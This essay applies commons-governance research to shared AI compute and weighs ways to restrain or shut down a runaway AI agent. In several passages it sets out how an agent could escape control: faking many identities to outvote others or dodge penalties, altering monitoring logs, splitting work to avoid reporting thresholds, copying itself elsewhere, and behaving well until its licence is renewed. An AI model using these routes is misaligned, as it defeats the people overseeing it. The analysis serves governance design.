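Cheap ways to settle disputes help poor users, but they also help a dominant user that can file hundreds of complaints at almost no cost. The right to organise was meant to protect users from officials who impose unsuitable rules. When the threat comes from another user, the weaker ones may need officials to step in, as the Supreme Court did when it ordered equal access to the St Louis terminals. Several layers of organisation therefore help, because weaker users can appeal to a body outside the dominant user's control. Open networks of AI agents mostly lack such a body. Reid and colleagues point out that no central body has the standing to issue identities or shut agents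 down across the whole network.

### Collective choice, monitoring and penalties

A powerful agent could dominate a group's votes by posing as many members if each member gets one vote, or by using its wealth to contribute more if votes are weighted by contribution. Critics cited by Cox and colleagues argue that powerful locals or outside officials may make the real decisions even where users have a formal say.

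A strong user can also block a rule that would benefit the group. *Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, 2002) describes research on shrimp fishers in South Texas, where individual quotas would have been too hard to run and the only practical limit was the same quota for everyone. If each crew may catch 10 loads, a crew that would have caught 12 gives up 2, but one that would have caught 40 gives up 30. The most productive crews therefore have the most reason to oppose the limit, and the others can't easily impose it without their agreement.

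Monitors who answer to the users have the best record in the table. Cox and colleagues describe two guarded forests in Nepal. In one, local households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to cut too much timber. Some farmers in Peru irrigate one block of fields at a time, so that neighbours can see anyone who takes extra water.

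Users of shared computing can't see how much their neighbours use, so operators rely on logs and reports, which an agent with enough access may be able to alter. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can attack or capture the systems that verify them. They also describe early work on shared reputation scores, which agents would compile from their reports on one another. This resembles Ostrom's monitoring by users, but an actor that runs 600 of the 1,000 agents filing reports is mostly monitoring itself. People may also take days or weeks to notice what a program does in minutes. Monitoring is most likely to keep working when one user dominates if it relies on physical measurements, such as the electricity entering a building, and if the monitor's income doesn't depend on that user.

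Small first penalties make sense among neighbours, who make honest mistakes and have to keep living together, but an agent with many names can exploit such penalties. Suppose breaking a rule brings in $5, and the fine is $2 for a first offence and $10 for a second. A member with one name gains $3 by breaking the rule once and would lose $5 by breaking it again. An agent with 100 names can commit 100 first offences and gain $300.

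The calculation also assumes that monitors catch every offence. If they inspect one user in sixteen, the fine has to be more than $80 to deter a gain of $5. The economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues tested that inspection rate in a forest-harvesting game played by villagers who depended on local resources. Players who faced the official limit took more from the forest than players who had no such limit but could talk face to face.

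Automatic limits work better than fines against a fast agent because they take effect before anyone has to prove an offence. Reid and colleagues suggest "circuit breakers" that cap how quickly an agent can act and how much it can consume in total. However, a separate cap for each agent fails if one actor runs hundreds of them.

### Farmers at the wrong end of the canal

The best field evidence on unequal users comes from irrigation, where farmers nearest the source get water first. In *From position to payoff*, Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) ran an irrigation game with 60 rice farmers in northern Bangladesh. The farmers played in groups of five, without talking, and took turns drawing water from a shared pump in a randomly assigned order.

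For each step back in the order, a farmer got about 2.1 fewer units of water and earned about 2 fewer tokens. If the steps were even, the last farmer earned about 8 tokens less than the first. The farmers at the back behaved much like the others, but there was less water left by the time their turn came.

After ten rounds, the researchers introduced quotas based on the needs of each crop. The quotas ended over-extraction, but farmers at the back still got too little water. Suppose five farmers each have a quota of 10 units, and the pump supplies 35 units instead of the usual 50. The first three take 10 each, the fourth gets 5 and the fifth gets nothing, even though nobody has exceeded the quota. An AI agent that reacts in milliseconds would usually be near the front of any queue that serves requests in order of arrival, so a quota alone would not protect slower users from it.

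In the last ten rounds, the farmers rotated their turns and faced audits and penalties. Their incomes then became more stable after a shortage, though the first drop may have been slightly larger. This preliminary paper describes the three sets of rules as always coming in the same order, so practice at the game could explain part of the difference, though Zaman and colleagues found little sign of learning within each set.

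Downstream farmers have some power if those upstream need their labour. Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues tested this in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* with villagers in Colombia and Thailand, who first had to contribute to creating the shared resource. When some players took an unequal share in one round, contributions fell in the next, so a greedy upstream user had less to take.

Other users can lose their bargaining power when the equipment improves. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that in Wai Fung Lam's study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, those with modern structures for diverting the river performed worse. Lam thinks the structures strengthened the bargaining position of farmers near the source, probably because they no longer needed everyone else's help with repairs. A capable AI system that maintained its own machines would likewise have less reason to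 bargain with other users.

Shared irrigation systems generally do worse where users' incomes differ widely. In 27 systems that Shui Yan Tang compiled from published studies, users kept the rules and maintained the canals well in 89% of the systems with small income differences, 75% of those with moderate differences and 17% of those with large ones. Tang cautioned against relying too heavily on these figures, because many studies in his collection did not report incomes. But a survey of 48 systems in southern India also found worse maintenance where land ownership was more unequal.

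### Olson's case for the dominant user

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that inequality can help a group look after something it shares, because one member may have so large an interest in it that he gains "even if he has to pay all of the cost himself" (quoted in Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson).

Suppose a canal needs repairs that cost $100 and would bring its users $300 in total. With ten equal users, each would gain $30, so none would pay for the repairs alone. If one user gets 40% of the benefit, it gains $120 and will pay the full cost, while the other nine share $180 without paying. In this example, any user whose share is above a third would gain enough to pay for the repairs alone.

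In a study of 123 infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan, maintenance got worse as inequality rose from a low level, but improved again when inequality was very high. A plausible explanation is that moderate inequality makes it harder to agree on who pays, while no one is large enough to do the work alone.

Olson's dominant user has reason to maintain a shared resource only if it will need that resource for a long time. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe large herd owners in Mali and Mauritania, usually absentees, who took much less interest than small herders in preventing overgrazing. In Senegal, a national farming organisation cleared a forest to grow groundnuts and exhausted the soil, and it could then open up new land elsewhere. An AI system that can copy itself to another data centre can leave more easily than any herd owner.

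The large user also can't repair the canal without helping the other users, but the controller of a cluster can keep every machine in excellent condition and still lock the others out. As Olson would predict, an agent that carried most of its work over shared cables would have good reason to keep them running, but he gives no reason to expect it to leave room for anyone else.

### The instruments available

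Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control computing power more easily than other inputs to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises their reasons: compute is detectable and countable, its owners can keep people from using it, and a handful of companies control chip manufacturing. Several ways of controlling compute rely on one or more of these properties.

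| Instrument | Route to capture it blocks | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for cloud customers | False identities | Cloud companies, on government orders | US rule proposed in January 2024, not final a year later |
| Reports of large compute use | Building up compute in secret | Governments | EU duty since August 2025; US order revoked in January 2025 |
| Cloud competition inquiries | Control of a chokepoint | European Commission; UK competition authority | EU preliminary view in June 2026; UK recommendation in July 2025 |
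| EU Data Act switching rules | Control of a chokepoint | National authorities in the EU | In force since September 2025 |
| Public computing programmes | Buying up the supply | The agencies that run them | Operating in the US and Europe |
| Licences for an agent's compute | Overuse, and long use of hijacked chips | The licence issuer and the chip | A mathematical model, with early hardware prototypes |

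The American proposal would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. Reid and colleagues go further and propose one basic credential per person, with every agent tied to the person responsible for it. This would make per-user limits and quotas on links and clusters work again. However, a real person or company could still rent machines on an agent's behalf, and whoever hijacks a machine can use its owner's valid account.

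Reporting rules mostly cover training. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train. If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach that figure. An AI system running thousands of copies of a finished model would never reach it, because it would not be training anything. The US executive order that President Trump revoked also required reporting of any single cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, whatever it was running. That kind of rule is more useful against capture, but an agent could escape it by spreading its work over twenty smaller clusters.

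The competition inquiries concern the companies that own the machines. In *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the European Commission announced three investigations. Two were to determine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", services that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The third concerned how well the Digital Markets Act works for cloud computing. In its June announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the Commission took the preliminary view that both services should count as gatekeepers, even though neither meets the law's size thresholds.

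Gatekeepers are barred from favouring their own services or making it hard for customers to leave, according to TechRepublic's *Europe Unleashes Cloud Market Investigations on AWS and Microsoft*. The Commission aimed to finish investigating AWS and Microsoft within twelve months, and the companies would then have six months to comply, so a decision on schedule in November 2026 would not take full effect until about May 2027. The British authority finished its own inquiry in July 2025. It recommended considering both companies for a special status that would allow it to set rules for them, but the recommendation did not bind either of them.

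The Data Act already requires cloud companies in the EU to help customers move their data and software to a competitor, and from January 2027 they will be banned from charging for it. This makes it harder to lock in customers, but it helps only if the competitor has spare capacity. None of these competition rules limits how much compute a company can own or use itself.

Public computing programmes could help people whom richer buyers have priced out. Garrido-Merchán discusses the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the EuroHPC programme in Europe, which opened its supercomputers to AI training after a 2024 rule change. He notes that officials decide who gets time on the machines, so neither programme is the self-governed commons that Ostrom described. Having officials decide may help against a dominant user, which can't simply outbid or outvote the others. But the programmes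 are small. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, or less than 0.04% of the world's stock if each counts as one H100.

### A licence that runs out

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving an AI agent compute only for as long as the people it affects agree. Supporters and opponents each contribute a special currency that the agent itself can't hold. If the supporters win by a large enough margin, the agent receives a signed licence to use a limited amount of compute for a limited period. Its chips would not run without one. Independent safety tests would set a maximum that no amount of support could raise.

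The proposal measures each side's support in a way that favours numbers over wealth. It takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the total:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, which gives them a combined score of (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent contributes 36 units and scores 36. The supporters win, although they contributed only 20 units in total.

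This works only if each contributor is a different person. If the opponent divides the 36 units evenly among nine false names, the score becomes (9 × 2)² = 324, and the opponent wins easily. Splitting a contribution evenly among n names multiplies its score by n. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system has already verified everyone's identity.

The agent could also try to influence the people who vote on it, for example by behaving well until they renew its licence. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem, and they exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. They also accept that a regulator might have to require the scheme, since a commercial company might not adopt it willingly. Such licences could therefore restrain an ordinary agent that uses too much, but the most dangerous agents would need something stronger.

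### Central control or dispersal?

The best argument for central control is that an AI system can copy its files easily but needs a physical processor to run. A cloud company can already check its customers, keep records of their use and switch off their machines. If a few organisations controlled nearly all the large clusters, they could cut off a runaway agent within hours. If millions of people owned the same chips instead, someone would have to find and clean every machine, because an agent that survived on a few of them could start again.

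The best argument for spreading compute widely is that central control gives someone the power to cut off other users' access. A government could use that power against its critics, a company could use it against competitors, and neither is likely to give it up once an emergency is over. Garrido-Merchán adds that the organisations that control compute also decide what gets built and tested. An AI system might seize the power to cut off access too, especially if its owners had put it in charge of watching for misuse. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, warn that badly designed rules could concentrate power.

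A simple model can illustrate both dangers. Suppose several holders own equal amounts of compute, and a runaway agent is using machines that belong to each of them. Each holder has a 95% chance of removing the agent from their machines within a day. Separately, an attacker trying to control the compute has a 5% chance of success against each holder.

| Number of holders | Chance that all of them remove the agent in a day | Chance that the attacker controls more than half the compute |
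|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

Both sides are right about dispersal, which protects against capture but also makes a clean removal unlikely. People who most fear a runaway agent will want fewer holders than people who most fear an abusive government or company. We can't tell from the model which danger is greater.

The power to switch machines off can be held by people who don't own them. Suppose five separate bodies each hold a key, and any three can together cut an agent off everywhere. If each has a 95% chance of responding in time, at least three will do so 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a 5% chance of gaining each key would get at least three only about 0.1% of the time. On paper, this is more reliable and harder to capture than a single keyholder, and it resembles the layered organisation in Ostrom's eighth principle.

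The arithmetic depends on the five keyholders failing independently. If they all used the same AI model to judge requests, one flaw in it could mislead them all, and if they were all in one country, its government could give them the same order. Keyholders in different countries would be harder to capture together, but an agent might keep copying itself while they disagreed about whether it was dangerous.
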